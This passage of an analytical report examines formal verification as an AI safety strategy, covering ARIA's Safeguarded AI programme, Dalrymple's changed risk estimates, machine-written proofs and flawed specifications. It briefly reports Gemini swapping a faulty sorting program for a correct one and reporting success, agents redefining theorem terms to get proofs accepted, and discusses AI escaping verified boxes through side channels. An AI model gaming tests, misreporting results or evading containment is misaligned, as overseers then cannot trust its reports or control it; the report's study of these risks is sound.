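The guarantee is also weaker than readers may expect from the word "proof", because it covers average accuracy over all lists. A network could satisfy it and still fail on one particular list every time. Testing the network on a million random lists would estimate the same average to within about a hundredth of a percentage point. For this task, the proofs are more useful as a measure of how well people understand the network than as a safety check.

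Later researchers have mostly used compact proofs to grade explanations that come from elsewhere, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them as a method for doing so. An accurate explanation gives a tight bound, and a simple one gives a short proof. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues, including Gross, had applied this test in 2024 to networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network produced no useful bound, which exposed gaps that other researchers had missed. A large model would require a far greater saving than the threefold one achieved on this toy problem.

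### Presuming independence

Gross and colleagues suspected that there is often no short explanation of why small errors do not accumulate across a network's layers. If the errors cancel only because they are unrelated, there is no structure for a proof to use. They suggested that future work might replace worst-case bounds with what they called typical-case heuristic guarantees.

That idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that funded their project. The commenter who argued with Omohundro also recommended the idea. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, set it out with Eric Neyman and Mark Xu in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A heuristic argument, in their sense, starts by assuming that quantities are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Each new connection then corrects the estimate.

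Mathematicians have long reasoned like this about prime numbers. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If n being prime were unrelated to n + 2 being prime, both would be prime in about one case in 190. But n and n + 2 are either both even or both odd, and their divisibility by other small numbers is also related. Correcting for this raises the estimate to about one in 145, which agrees well with actual counts. The estimate is useful, although it doesn't prove anything about a particular pair.

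Omohundro's example shows how the method differs from using intervals. Let x be equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the two copies of x in x − x were independent, the variance of the result would be 1/12 + 1/12, or 1/6, giving a typical deviation of about 0.41. Once someone points out that both copies are the same number, the estimate drops to zero. Both methods are too pessimistic until they account for this connection.

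For x + x, however, only the heuristic method goes wrong. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 2], which is correct. Presuming independence again gives a typical deviation of 0.41, but the true figure is 0.58, so this time the estimate is too low. A heuristic estimate can be wrong in either direction, whereas an interval can only be too wide. This matters most for an AI that has a hidden trigger or behaves badly only when it recognises an opportunity, because many parts of the network would then act together in a way nobody has noticed. ARC's researchers hope to find explanations complete enough to reveal such connections, but a verification researcher could fairly object that the method gives no warning when an explanation misses one.

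Early tests gave mixed results. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried to estimate how often small language models produce outputs too rare for ordinary random testing to catch. One approach, closer to heuristic arguments, fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolated from it. Another sampled inputs that were more likely to produce the rare output, then corrected for the bias. Both beat ordinary random testing, but the biased sampling was more accurate.

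Christiano's background makes this programme hard to assign to either camp. His doctorate is in theoretical computer science, where researchers usually want guarantees that hold for every input. He also helped develop the method of training AI on human preferences that made modern chatbots possible. He and Gross both knew how to prove worst-case bounds, and they came to consider average-case reasoning for large networks at least partly because they understood what the proofs would have to show.

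## David Dalrymple and the Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple, one of two lead authors on the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, became much less worried about AI without losing faith in proofs. *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, quotes him describing himself as "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys". In the same interview, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5 per cent. Until January 2026, he had put the chance of human extinction at 40 to 50 per cent. His education was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the change.

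Dalrymple is a software engineer who worked at Twitter and co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. In 2022 he published a plan for containing powerful AI, the Open Agency Architecture. For almost three years, until spring 2026, he directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme was based on ideas similar to those in his plan.

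### The original design

An early version of ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* gave the programme's aim as developing safety standards for "transformational AI". The work had three technical areas. One, Scaffolding, would create a common language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. In another, a single non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use the platform. Teams in the third would apply the resulting gatekeeper to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

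For an electricity grid, the Scaffolding researchers would provide a way to describe how power flows and the limits it must stay within. The machine-learning team's AI would design a controller and prove that it keeps the flow within those limits. An applications team would then test the controller with a grid operator.

The grid was only a demonstration. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis (May 2026), that the original plan was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers. The plan therefore needed companies and governments to cooperate, as well as technology that worked.

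### The pivot and the handover

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the main phase of the machine-learning area shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had found the same trend. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon acquire most of the skills the £18 million was supposed to pay for. When he told colleagues he would probably reject every applicant, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

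ARIA redirected the money to the toolkit and expanded the toolkit's scope beyond the control of physical systems to include verifying software and hardware and auditing groups of AI agents. ARIA said it believed in the programme's vision as strongly as before, and its explanation gives no sign that anyone was disappointed with proofs.

In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of the applications area, for a different reason. According to its current page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. The demonstration made sense only if companies might hold back their most dangerous models, and ARIA concluded that events had disproved that hypothesis. A gatekeeper on a grid controller does not stop an attacker who can use an equally powerful model directly.

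In January 2026, Dalrymple cut his probability of AI-caused human extinction to between 5 and 8 per cent, even if nobody made further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. On 1 April he announced that he was leaving to pursue what he calls "Alignment with Awakening", and Nora Ammann took over as director. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as normal, since its directors typically serve three years. ARIA lists Dalrymple as the programme's technical adviser, so he remains connected to it.

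Career interest explains this sequence poorly. Dalrymple stopped a large part of his own programme, and he announced his optimism while still running a project that existed because AI might not be trustworthy. His statements since April are weaker evidence because he now has a new approach to promote.

### What he gave up and what he kept

Dalrymple gave up on the world agreeing to contain powerful AI. From 2022 to 2025 he had assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would adopt his method or an equivalent one. In a January 2026 dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, by Vals and davidad, he said he had argued strongly for international governance at the Bletchley summit but no longer had much hope for it. He said political interest had faded, and that dangerous AI would spread anyway because of freely downloadable models and China's progress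 in chip-making.

In July he added an argument from game theory that China's leaders would rather race than slow down. He cited a Reuters report about a Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Even if the project fails, he argued, China's leaders have good reason to think it will succeed. He still considers narrower agreements possible, such as the United States and China both restricting their most capable models to vetted organisations.

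He still believes containment is technically possible. He compares unsafe AI to uranium, which is dangerous but useful inside a well-built vessel. Only proved results, such as software containing small neural networks, would leave the vessel, as in the gatekeeper design. He expects that engineers could build containers that even a superintelligence could not escape for another 20 or 30 years.

Like Ammann, Dalrymple would guard against hidden messages by requiring a provably unique solution. The specification for a protective mask might set its cost, weight and efficiency, then rank about 50 tie-breakers, such as the smoothest shape. He estimates that tasks of this kind generate 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. A commenter on Ammann's earlier post had asked GSAI's supporters for such an estimate. Dalrymple did not explain how he arrived at his figure, but if it is roughly right, containment would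 exclude about nine-tenths of the economy, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

Dalrymple's example of protection against engineered diseases is similarly modest. He would verify that an automated factory makes masks and nothing else, rather than try to prove that a genetic sequence is harmless. This is closer to Omohundro's approved list for DNA synthesizers than to Ammann's model of how viruses enter cells.

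Dalrymple's timetable has not slipped much. In 2022 he predicted that his plan would take five to ten years, while the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy expected it to take 30 to 60. In July 2026 Dalrymple still expected useful tools for modelling physical systems by the end of 2027. He thinks this is too late for their original purpose, because dangerous AI is arriving sooner than he planned for.

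Dalrymple has therefore found another use for the tools. He expects there to be both well-behaved and rogue AIs, and wants the well-behaved ones to form a coalition and defend everyone else. Proofs would let the coalition's members check one another's work without relying on trust.

Part of his case for the coalition is a simple calculation. If 20 AIs work together and each has a one in a thousand chance of betraying its users on a given day, he says, a majority will never do so. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least 11 fail on the same day is only about 2 in 10²⁸. But if all 20 share a flaw and fail together, the daily chance is still one in a thousand, or about 31 per cent over a year. When the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, raised this problem, Dalrymple replied that giving the AIs different standing instructions would probably make them diverse enough, and that using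 models from different companies would help further. Surprisingly for someone so committed to formal verification, he left this large assumption unproved and offered no measurements of how independent the failures would be.

### The evidence from talking to models

Dalrymple's optimism predates his work on verification. About 14 years ago he wrote on LessWrong that he was not worried about AI risk, because he thought advanced minds would naturally be drawn towards good values. He began to doubt this after DeepMind's Go programs beat the best human players. AlphaGo Zero troubled him most, because it surpassed the version trained on human games without using any, so a machine could evidently excel at strategy without picking up anything about human values.

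He continued to question each new language model to see whether it was becoming wise. He was unimpressed until 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 began to give answers he found promising. In *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, by Alfour and davidad, he claimed that the best models had come to understand what it means to be good and no longer just mirrored human values. He uses "natural abstraction" to mean a concept that any sufficiently capable mind would discover, as aliens would presumably discover integration.

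Dalrymple accepts that the models sometimes behave badly. He compares them to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in an exam, and who will improve with practice. He also thinks that learning from human writing gave them a starting point that AlphaGo Zero lacked. If so, further training, including training in which models help to improve their successors, should make models behave better rather than worse.

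Some of Dalrymple's evidence comes from public experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of a single scale, so training in one virtue should strengthen the others. The experiments support a link between different kinds of bad behaviour, but his argument also depends on a similar link between virtues, and on that link lasting as models become more capable.

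He also contrasts OpenAI's o3, which he calls a pathological liar, with Claude Opus 4.5, which he admires. OpenAI trained o3 largely on tasks with automatically checked answers, while Claude Opus 4.5 learned more from an AI that judged its answers against written principles. This fits his theory, but the models came from different companies and differed in many other ways.

Most of his confidence comes from talking with models. He told Alfour that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours, and that question-and-answer benchmarks cannot capture what they notice. In July he described his evidence as "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer the evidence". He therefore urges people to try the experiment for themselves.

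To justify moving from 45 per cent to 6.5 per cent, the midpoints of his two ranges, these conversations must provide evidence about 12 times as likely if AI will turn out safe as if it will not. Wise answers would be evidence that strong if dangerous models usually gave foolish ones, but a model that had only learned what thoughtful people like to hear would also give wise answers. Labenz had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 write the podcast's introduction, which includes this caveat about the model itself.

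### Did he update too far?

Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects aimed at slowing AI development, told Dalrymple that models regularly lied to him. He argued that it is easier for a model to learn what people believe about goodness than to learn what is good. If models had learned what is good, he would expect visible results, such as solutions to long-standing coordination problems or moral disputes. Dalrymple made the checkable prediction that many classic moral dilemmas would be visibly closer to a resolution by 2032.

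Alfour also thought that the conversations had distorted Dalrymple's judgement. He argued that people who spend many hours with any source pick up its associations and tastes, and that a chatbot does not correct these as reality would. Dalrymple conceded much of this. He said he would have avoided language models if his own "epistemic integrity" had been his priority, and he recommended that some people avoid them as a precaution. If Alfour is right, Dalrymple's background did change, because thousands of hours with chatbots had trained him to judge evidence in a new way.

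Ivan Vendrov wrote on LessWrong that either the models had fooled someone who understood the risks better than almost anyone, or technical alignment was basically solved. A less dramatic possibility is that today's models are fairly well behaved for reasons that will not last. One commenter similarly doubted that anyone could have enough evidence that this behaviour would survive a major change in how AI works. Another, discussing a different heavy user of chatbots, thought affection was a more likely source of error than manipulation, since people often grow fond of what they study.

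Several specialists who work directly with models are more cautious than Dalrymple. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, told *Transformer* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that overseeing superhuman models is the crucial untested problem. Contrary to what the disciplinary explanation predicts, these empirical researchers hesitate to extrapolate from current models, while Dalrymple, who advocates formal verification, relies on his experience of them.

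Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, has written that the risk from misalignment could fall to 7 per cent if governments coordinated and invested heavily in safety. Dalrymple reached almost the same figure while assuming that alignment would make no further progress and that coordination was unlikely. Stuart Russell, who signed the Guaranteed Safe AI paper with him, said in December 2025 that companies need to make AI millions of times safer and will not do so without regulation.

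Dalrymple is less relaxed than Vendrov's summary implies. In January he called a risk of 5 to 8 per cent unacceptable. He told Alfour that critical systems should definitely not rely on language models unless the models are required to use formal verification tools, and he wanted AI to rewrite all critical software in verified code.

### What the programme funds now

Safeguarded AI now does work similar to rewriting critical software. In the second thesis, Ammann replaces the hope of a global consensus on gatekeepers with the aim of making society more resilient. ARIA has committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

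ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page describes projects in which "blue teams" use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams must state which attacks the proofs cover. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate "red team" tries to break each system. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* listing put the awards at £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each blue team and £2 million to £3 million for the red team.

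The attacks matter because errors in verified systems tend to lie outside the proved parts, as Fonseca's team found in 2017. They are also the kind of practical demonstration Hatfield-Dodds had asked for. But success would not answer his main objection, because he doubted proofs about laboratories and societies far more than proofs about software. Ammann plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

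The rest of the programme is developing those tools, and Ammann expects AI agents to use them most. One tool is a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, so many agents can build on one another's results without trusting one another. People would focus on the specifications and assumptions. Other researchers are studying how the people affected by a system can help decide which risks its specification should allow.

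The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann's open questions include whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, so her plan does not depend on Dalrymple's belief that the models are becoming good.

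## How cheap machine-written proofs changed opinions in 2025 and 2026

When ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the skills it was meant to fund. They learned to write proofs within about a year. Many people had rejected formal verification mainly because of the labour it required, so the drop in labour is a useful test. It should change those people's minds but not the minds of other critics.

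### What the success rates measure

In *Provably Safe AI*, a November 2025 talk, Tegmark reported that AI could write verified code for 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. On an easier task, in which people supply the code and AI only has to get the prover to accept it, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

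The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote. "Vericoding" means having AI write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. In one task, the program must add two numbers given as lists of binary digits. The specification requires that the result contain only 0s and 1s and that its value equal the sum of the two inputs. If the checker rejects the program or proof, the AI sees the error messages and tries again. It gets five attempts on most tasks.

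Tegmark's percentages count a task as solved if any of the models tested solved it. The best single model did less well:

| Task | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, program and proof | 82% | 67.5% |
| Rust, program and proof | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean, program and proof | 27% | 17.9% |
| Dafny, proof only | 96% | 89% |

The rise from 68 to 96 per cent therefore compares one model in 2024 with several in 2025. Comparing the best model in each year gives a rise from 68 to 89 per cent, which is still fast. Results differ between the languages partly because Dafny's built-in prover does much of the reasoning, while in Lean the AI has to choose the steps. Bursuc and colleagues also suspected that the models had been trained on plenty of mathematics in Lean but few programs.

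These scores soon went out of date. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis supervised by Tegmark, Yao (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 423 of the Lean tasks. The nine models of 2025 had together solved about 31 per cent of them. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 per cent without prior reasoning or tools. When it could reason, search a library of known theorems and build on its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3 per cent within ten calls to the model, at about 15 cents a task, and 95 per cent within fifty. Much of the improvement thus came from changing how the model was used. On the proof-only Dafny task, the system *AxDafny* (2026) succeeded with 725 of 782 programs, or 92.7 per cent.

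Most of those programs are short, so sceptics could reasonably ask whether the results extend to real verification projects. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested a general coding agent on Iris, a framework for proving things about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. An expert can spend hours or days on a single Iris lemma (a small theorem used to prove larger ones). The agent, running Claude Opus 4.7 with up to 30 attempts at each lemma, proved all 4,257 in the framework's four core modules and all 217 about Rust's standard libraries without expert help. But proofs of these lemmas had already been published, and the model may have seen them in training, so the agent may do less well on new theorems.

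Coding agents can now prove theorems of this size for roughly a dollar each. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, tested agents on 100 theorems from 11 existing projects, including verified compilers and type systems. The standard coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI proved 93 to 100 of them without special tools, for $68 to $157 a run. Only 82 to 89 passed a stricter audit, which rejects proofs that depend on unapproved assumptions. Some of the existing projects contained unproved lemmas, so new proofs that used those lemmas were incomplete too.

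### Famous theorems in Lean

Machine-written proofs for some of the best-known open problems in mathematics appeared in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard problems. That proof also has a Lean version. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* covers another result with a machine-checked proof, which overturned the assumption that solving a basic type of logic puzzle always takes exponential time.

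These results make it hard to maintain that machines cannot find difficult proofs or that people cannot trust a proof too long to read. But famous conjectures are unusually favourable cases, because specialists settled what they mean long before anyone proved them. Miranda (2026) makes this point in *Asking the Right Question* about Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state and hundreds of pages to prove. A person has to check only that the Lean statement matches Fermat's. Miranda warns that "a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all", and nobody has a one-line statement of what a hospital's software should do.

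### Jane Street, Kleppmann and Irving

The clearest change of mind came at Jane Street, a trading firm whose staff already knew the field. The firm develops its own version of OCaml, a programming language with an unusually strict type system. Types are a light kind of formal method, since they rule out whole classes of error before a program runs. In June 2026, Yaron Minsky wrote on the firm's blog that he had spent 25 years telling people the firm was not interested in going further. "I'm not saying that anymore," he wrote, and announced a new formal methods team.

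Minsky does not quite think the firm was wrong. He cites the effort that went into seL4, the verified kernel, and says that so much work never made sense even for Jane Street's most critical software, apart from special cases such as hardware design. AI has reduced that effort, and he thinks it has also made verification more useful, because agents produce code faster than people can review it, and much of that code is overcomplicated and has odd bugs. Agents also work better with precise feedback. If the type system prevents two parts of a program from corrupting the data they share, an agent cannot introduce that error, whereas tests would catch it only sometimes.

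The post is also a recruitment advertisement, which gives Minsky a reason to sound enthusiastic, but he acknowledges that models still need human guidance through complex proofs. The change he describes fits an explanation based on effort much better than one based on training. People with deep backgrounds in programming languages rejected proofs for a quarter of a century, then adopted them once proofs took less work to write, although their training had not changed.

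Kleppmann (2025) had made the economic argument six months earlier in *Prediction*. He is best known for his work on distributed systems, and had used a proof assistant to verify some distributed algorithms. He wrote that for most systems the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of the proofs that would remove them, partly because users bear the cost of bugs and developers do not. He predicted that AI would make the proofs cost less than the bugs and bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering.

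In an invented example, a component has 1,000 lines and its bugs would cost $100,000. Verifying it by hand would take half a person-day per line, the rate Kleppmann gives for seL4. At $1,000 a day, that comes to $500,000, so verification isn't worth paying for. If AI writes the proofs for a few hundred dollars and a specialist spends ten days on the specification, the total is a little over $10,000, about a tenth of what the bugs would cost. Nearly all of that is for the specification. Kleppmann expects this too, and he considers it progress because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. He suspects that the limiting factor will soon be culture, since engineers will have to notice that the methods have become practical.

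Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute gives odds of more than 80 per cent to proofs, by the end of 2027, that the widely used compilers clang and gcc are correct, that Linux is memory-safe, and that a whole chip inside a major hardware company is correct. Verifying Linux's roughly 40 million lines of code at the rate of the whole seL4 project (20 person-years for 8,700 lines) would take about 92,000 person-years, although memory safety is a much weaker property than the full correctness proved for seL4. Irving is hard to place in either camp because he has trained neural networks to help theorem provers and also co-invented debate, a way of supervising AI by having two copies argue in front of a judge.

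Irving added a caveat about AI-written specifications. The difficulty is smallest for memory safety, because one rule covers all the code: a program must never read or write memory it has no right to use. A compiler needs a far longer specification, which must define the meaning of every construct in the source language and every instruction on the target chip. The verification company Galois describes a further obstacle in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*. Researchers have produced dozens of incompatible formal definitions of C, of how memory behaves and of the intermediate languages inside compilers, and proofs rarely combine across them. A proof that gcc respects one definition of C would not automatically help someone who had verified a program against another.

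The compilers, kernels and chips in Irving's forecast are good targets because their specifications are fairly stable. The forecast could therefore come true without anyone having learned how to specify what a household robot should do.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

The best evidence about specifications comes from an audit of CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming exercises, each with an English description and a formal specification written by a person. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI agents to audit every exercise and found errors in 80 of the specifications. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. An earlier check with property-based testing had flagged only 18 exercises.

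Proving was no longer the main difficulty. In the original evaluation of CLEVER, the models completed one exercise from start to finish. In the audit, the agents completed up to 96 per cent of the exercises that had sound specifications. Under the benchmark's own scoring, however, they got credit for at most 59 of the 161 exercises, largely because it compares each new specification with a reference that was often wrong.

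These were exercises that a competent programmer could finish in minutes, and specialists had written the specifications with care. People would probably not do better when writing specifications for a power station. However, AI agents found most of these errors, so making proofs easier to produce also makes specifications easier to check. An agent can try to prove that an obviously bad program meets a specification, and if it succeeds, the specification is too weak. This test does not resolve ambiguity. Sosso and colleagues found 13 more exercises whose English description could reasonably be read in two ways, and only the person who wanted the program can say which was intended.

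The vericoding benchmark has the same problem on a smaller scale. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, they judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak and another 15 per cent badly translated from other languages. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the AI had proved something other than what the task was meant to require.

An AI can also get a proof accepted by changing what the theorem means without changing its wording. In Lwin's example from Lean, an agent that redefines "greatest element" to mean any member of a set can prove that 3 is the greatest element of {3, 7, 9}. Lwin's system therefore checks that no new definition changes the meaning of a name in the theorem, and has a second AI review the proof without seeing how the first one produced it.

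*Lies, Damned Lies and Proofs* (January 2026), by two formal-methods practitioners, describes more ways that checking a program can go wrong. To verify a Python program in Lean, for example, someone first has to translate it. A proof that the translation behaves like the original may assume that the program eventually stops, so it is useless for a program that might run for ever. In another case, the practitioners gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked for a property-based test. Gemini wrote the test, but also replaced the program with a correct one, ran the test on that and reported success.

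They worry about the proof checkers too. In ordinary logic, any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so a bug that lets someone prove a falsehood can make every other proof worthless. The public bug tracker for Agda, another proof assistant, listed 74 resolved and 9 open reports of such bugs. Human mathematicians rarely look for these holes, but an AI trained to get proofs accepted may find them. One commenter replied that the holes reflect a lack of effort rather than any fundamental difficulty, and that Lean's small proof-checking core has no known holes. The commenter later pointed out that Lean now has a separate checking tool designed to withstand deliberate cheating. The reply seems right about checkers, which are small programs with an exact job. It does not apply to mistaken theorem statements, and the commenter still writes the main ones with as little AI help as possible.

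Agents do noticeably worse when they have to decide what to prove. *VeriBench*, a benchmark from a team led by Miranda, requires them to write the theorems as well as the proofs, and scores how well their theorems cover those in a reference solution. On a scale from 0 to 1, three leading agents scored 0.42, 0.36 and 0.23. Each score is a geometric mean of five factors, not a success rate, so one weak factor lowers it a lot. An agent with four perfect factors and a fifth of 0.1 would score 0.63. A reference solution can also leave out theorems that matter, as the audit of CLEVER showed.

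### Which objections lose force

The objection that proofs take too much labour has weakened the most. Critics could once argue against verifying a real system by scaling up the person-years that seL4 took, but that argument has much less force when proofs cost a dollar a theorem. Repairing proofs when a program changes should also become cheaper, though none of these tests measured that.

Scale remains an objection, though a weaker one than before. In most of the tests, each theorem was small and people had already divided the project into lemmas. One of the largest machine-written developments Lwin reports is a 28,600-line proof about a system of logic used in proof assistants, which GPT-6 Astra wrote with strategic guidance from a person. It is about a seventh as long as the original seL4 proof. The separate proofs for a large system must also fit together, and Galois, a verification company,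 says they mostly don't.

Machine-written proofs have barely helped with world models. A machine can now prove in minutes that a car braking at 5 m/s² will stop in time, but the proof does not establish how slippery the road is. In principle, people can include more of the physical system in the theorem, such as the compiler, the chip or the temperature of a reactor. *Lies, Damned Lies and Proofs* points out that each addition makes the theorem longer, and that people have to check that the new part describes the real thing. Machine provers make it practical to prove these longer theorems, but do not make them easier to read. For DNA, nobody has a formal definition of harm to put in the theorem, so machine provers cannot yet help.

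Machine-written proofs also do little for anyone who wants a guarantee about a large network's weights, because the property they want to prove may be false. Tegmark avoids this problem in *Provably Safe AI* by proposing that people never deploy their most powerful networks. They would use the networks to discover algorithms, have AI rewrite those algorithms as ordinary software with proofs, and run only that software. He compares this to asking an engineer who has found a better way to fly a rocket to write the method down instead of steering the rocket. His team is applying verification to the messaging app Signal.

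The proposal depends on how much of a network's ability people can write down as a program. Tegmark conjectures that this share grows with intelligence, since people can explain more of what they know than cats can, but he offers no measurements. The conjecture is plausible for navigation or scheduling, where people can say what a good answer is, but much less plausible for recognising a pedestrian. Hatfield-Dodds objected in 2024 that explicit software would not match learned systems at what they do best, and the benchmarks provide no evidence against this.

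People who work on formal methods disagree about how much can be formally specified. Miranda thinks that most of what people care about, including love, could in principle be expressed mathematically. Quinn Dougherty, who co-wrote the vericoding benchmark, sets a much narrower limit. He is confident about pure functions, such as absolute value, which only turn inputs into outputs. He expects a powerful AI to exploit any formal specification of human values, and he has given up on proofs about the networks themselves. In his view, the work by Gross and colleagues on tiny transformers was close to a negative result, because the same kind of proof would take far too many resources for a real model. Both men are enthusiastic about proof, so their training does not explain the difference.

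Cheap machine-written proofs have nevertheless changed what Dougherty thinks is worth trying. Many AI safety researchers used to dismiss the idea of keeping a powerful AI in a box because they thought it would talk or hack its way out. He still thinks a sufficiently advanced AI could escape a verified box through physical side channels, such as the timing of its answers. But he is betting that AI will become far better than people at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous, and that a gatekeeper could contain it in the period between. The proofs of October 2026 are good evidence that AI is acquiring the necessary skill. How long the period will last depends on AI's other abilities, on which a specialist in proofs has no special authority.

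## Surveys and experiments on whether background predicts judgement

Miranda and Dougherty are both enthusiastic about proofs but disagree about how much people can specify. Two people are too few to show whether training matters on average. Testing that would require many people from several fields to judge the same proposal. Nobody has done this for provable AI safety, although several surveys are similar.

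Garavel and colleagues polled formal-methods experts in 2020. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which areas of AI reliability and security merit more funding. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ranked priorities for protecting AI systems and defending against them. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) compared how researchers from different disciplines value experiments and interviews with people.

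| Year of publication | Who answered | What they judged | Results compared by field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 130 formal-methods experts, of 170 invited | The past, present and future of formal methods | No |
| 2025 | 53 experts from universities, industry and civil society, of 515 invited | 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security | Not in the ranking |
| July 2026 | More than 20 leaders and experts in AI, security and policy | Priorities for AI security | Not in the ranking |
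| August 2026 | 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics | Research methods that involve human subjects | Yes |

### Disagreement within formal methods

About 38 per cent of the 2020 respondents thought people could design trustworthy systems without formal methods, and the rest disagreed. Two respondents picked at random would give opposite answers about 47 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent in an evenly split group. Knowing that someone is an expert in formal methods therefore doesn't help much in guessing their answer.

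Part of this disagreement is about what "formal methods" means. Garavel and colleagues defined the term at the start of the questionnaire, but the comments showed that respondents still used it in at least four ways. Some meant any use of mathematics in computer science, some meant only methods based on full proofs, and others included the type checks and assertions that ordinary programmers use every day. Someone who counts type checks can truthfully say that very little trustworthy software exists without formal methods, while someone who counts only proofs can point to the aircraft and telephone exchanges that Hoare discussed in 1996, which worked well with hardly any proof.

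Any study that sorts people by background would face the same ambiguity. Jane Street's programmers, for example, have used a strict type system for decades, mostly without writing proofs. Whether they count as part of the formal-methods group depends on how the study defines it, and reclassifying them could change the result.

Some of the experts disliked the questionnaire itself. They wanted to know what "trustworthy" meant, or exactly how a partial failure differs from a partial success. The organisers had expected the opening questions to be easy, but came to believe that these questions had discouraged a few people from continuing. They attributed the complaints to a culture based on mathematical rigour. The complaints are a small sign that fields differ in their habits of judging evidence, though nobody gave machine-learning researchers the same questions to see whether they would complain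 as much. They are also a practical problem, because the people with the strongest habits may be the least willing to answer a survey about them.

The organisers collected no information about respondents' backgrounds and, because they had promised anonymity, did not link each person's answers across questions. It is therefore impossible to check whether people who build verification tools answered differently from people who only use them. The organisers drew their first list of names from the chairs and invited speakers of a conference on industrial uses of formal methods, then added other key figures in the field. The list probably left out researchers who had trained in verification, lost faith in it and moved to machine learning. Such researchers are the most informative for separating the effects of training from those of self-selection.

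In June 2026 Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving surveyed formal-methods specialists about uses of their methods in AI safety, a topic closer to this dispute. Irving is the researcher who expects proofs of the main C compilers by the end of 2027. Such a survey can show which uses specialists consider important and which they consider feasible, and it can reveal doubts that the field's public advocates leave out. Finding out whether the specialists' training is responsible for their answers would require asking the same questions of people without that training.

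### Specialists who rate their own subjects

O'Brien and colleagues surveyed people from many parts of AI safety, but the answers are hard to compare because respondents rated areas within their own expertise. Each respondent chose one or more of 20 categories that matched their expertise, then rated the areas in those categories from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage. Tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's "promise" score, out of 25, was the product of its two average ratings.

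The results favoured practical work over theory. Six of the ten most promising areas were about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and the top area was predicting which abilities emerge as models grow. Specialists in evaluations and theory each scored their own field. So although the ranking seems to reflect the preferences of empirical machine learning researchers, theory might have scored lower only because theorists are more modest about what $10 million can buy.

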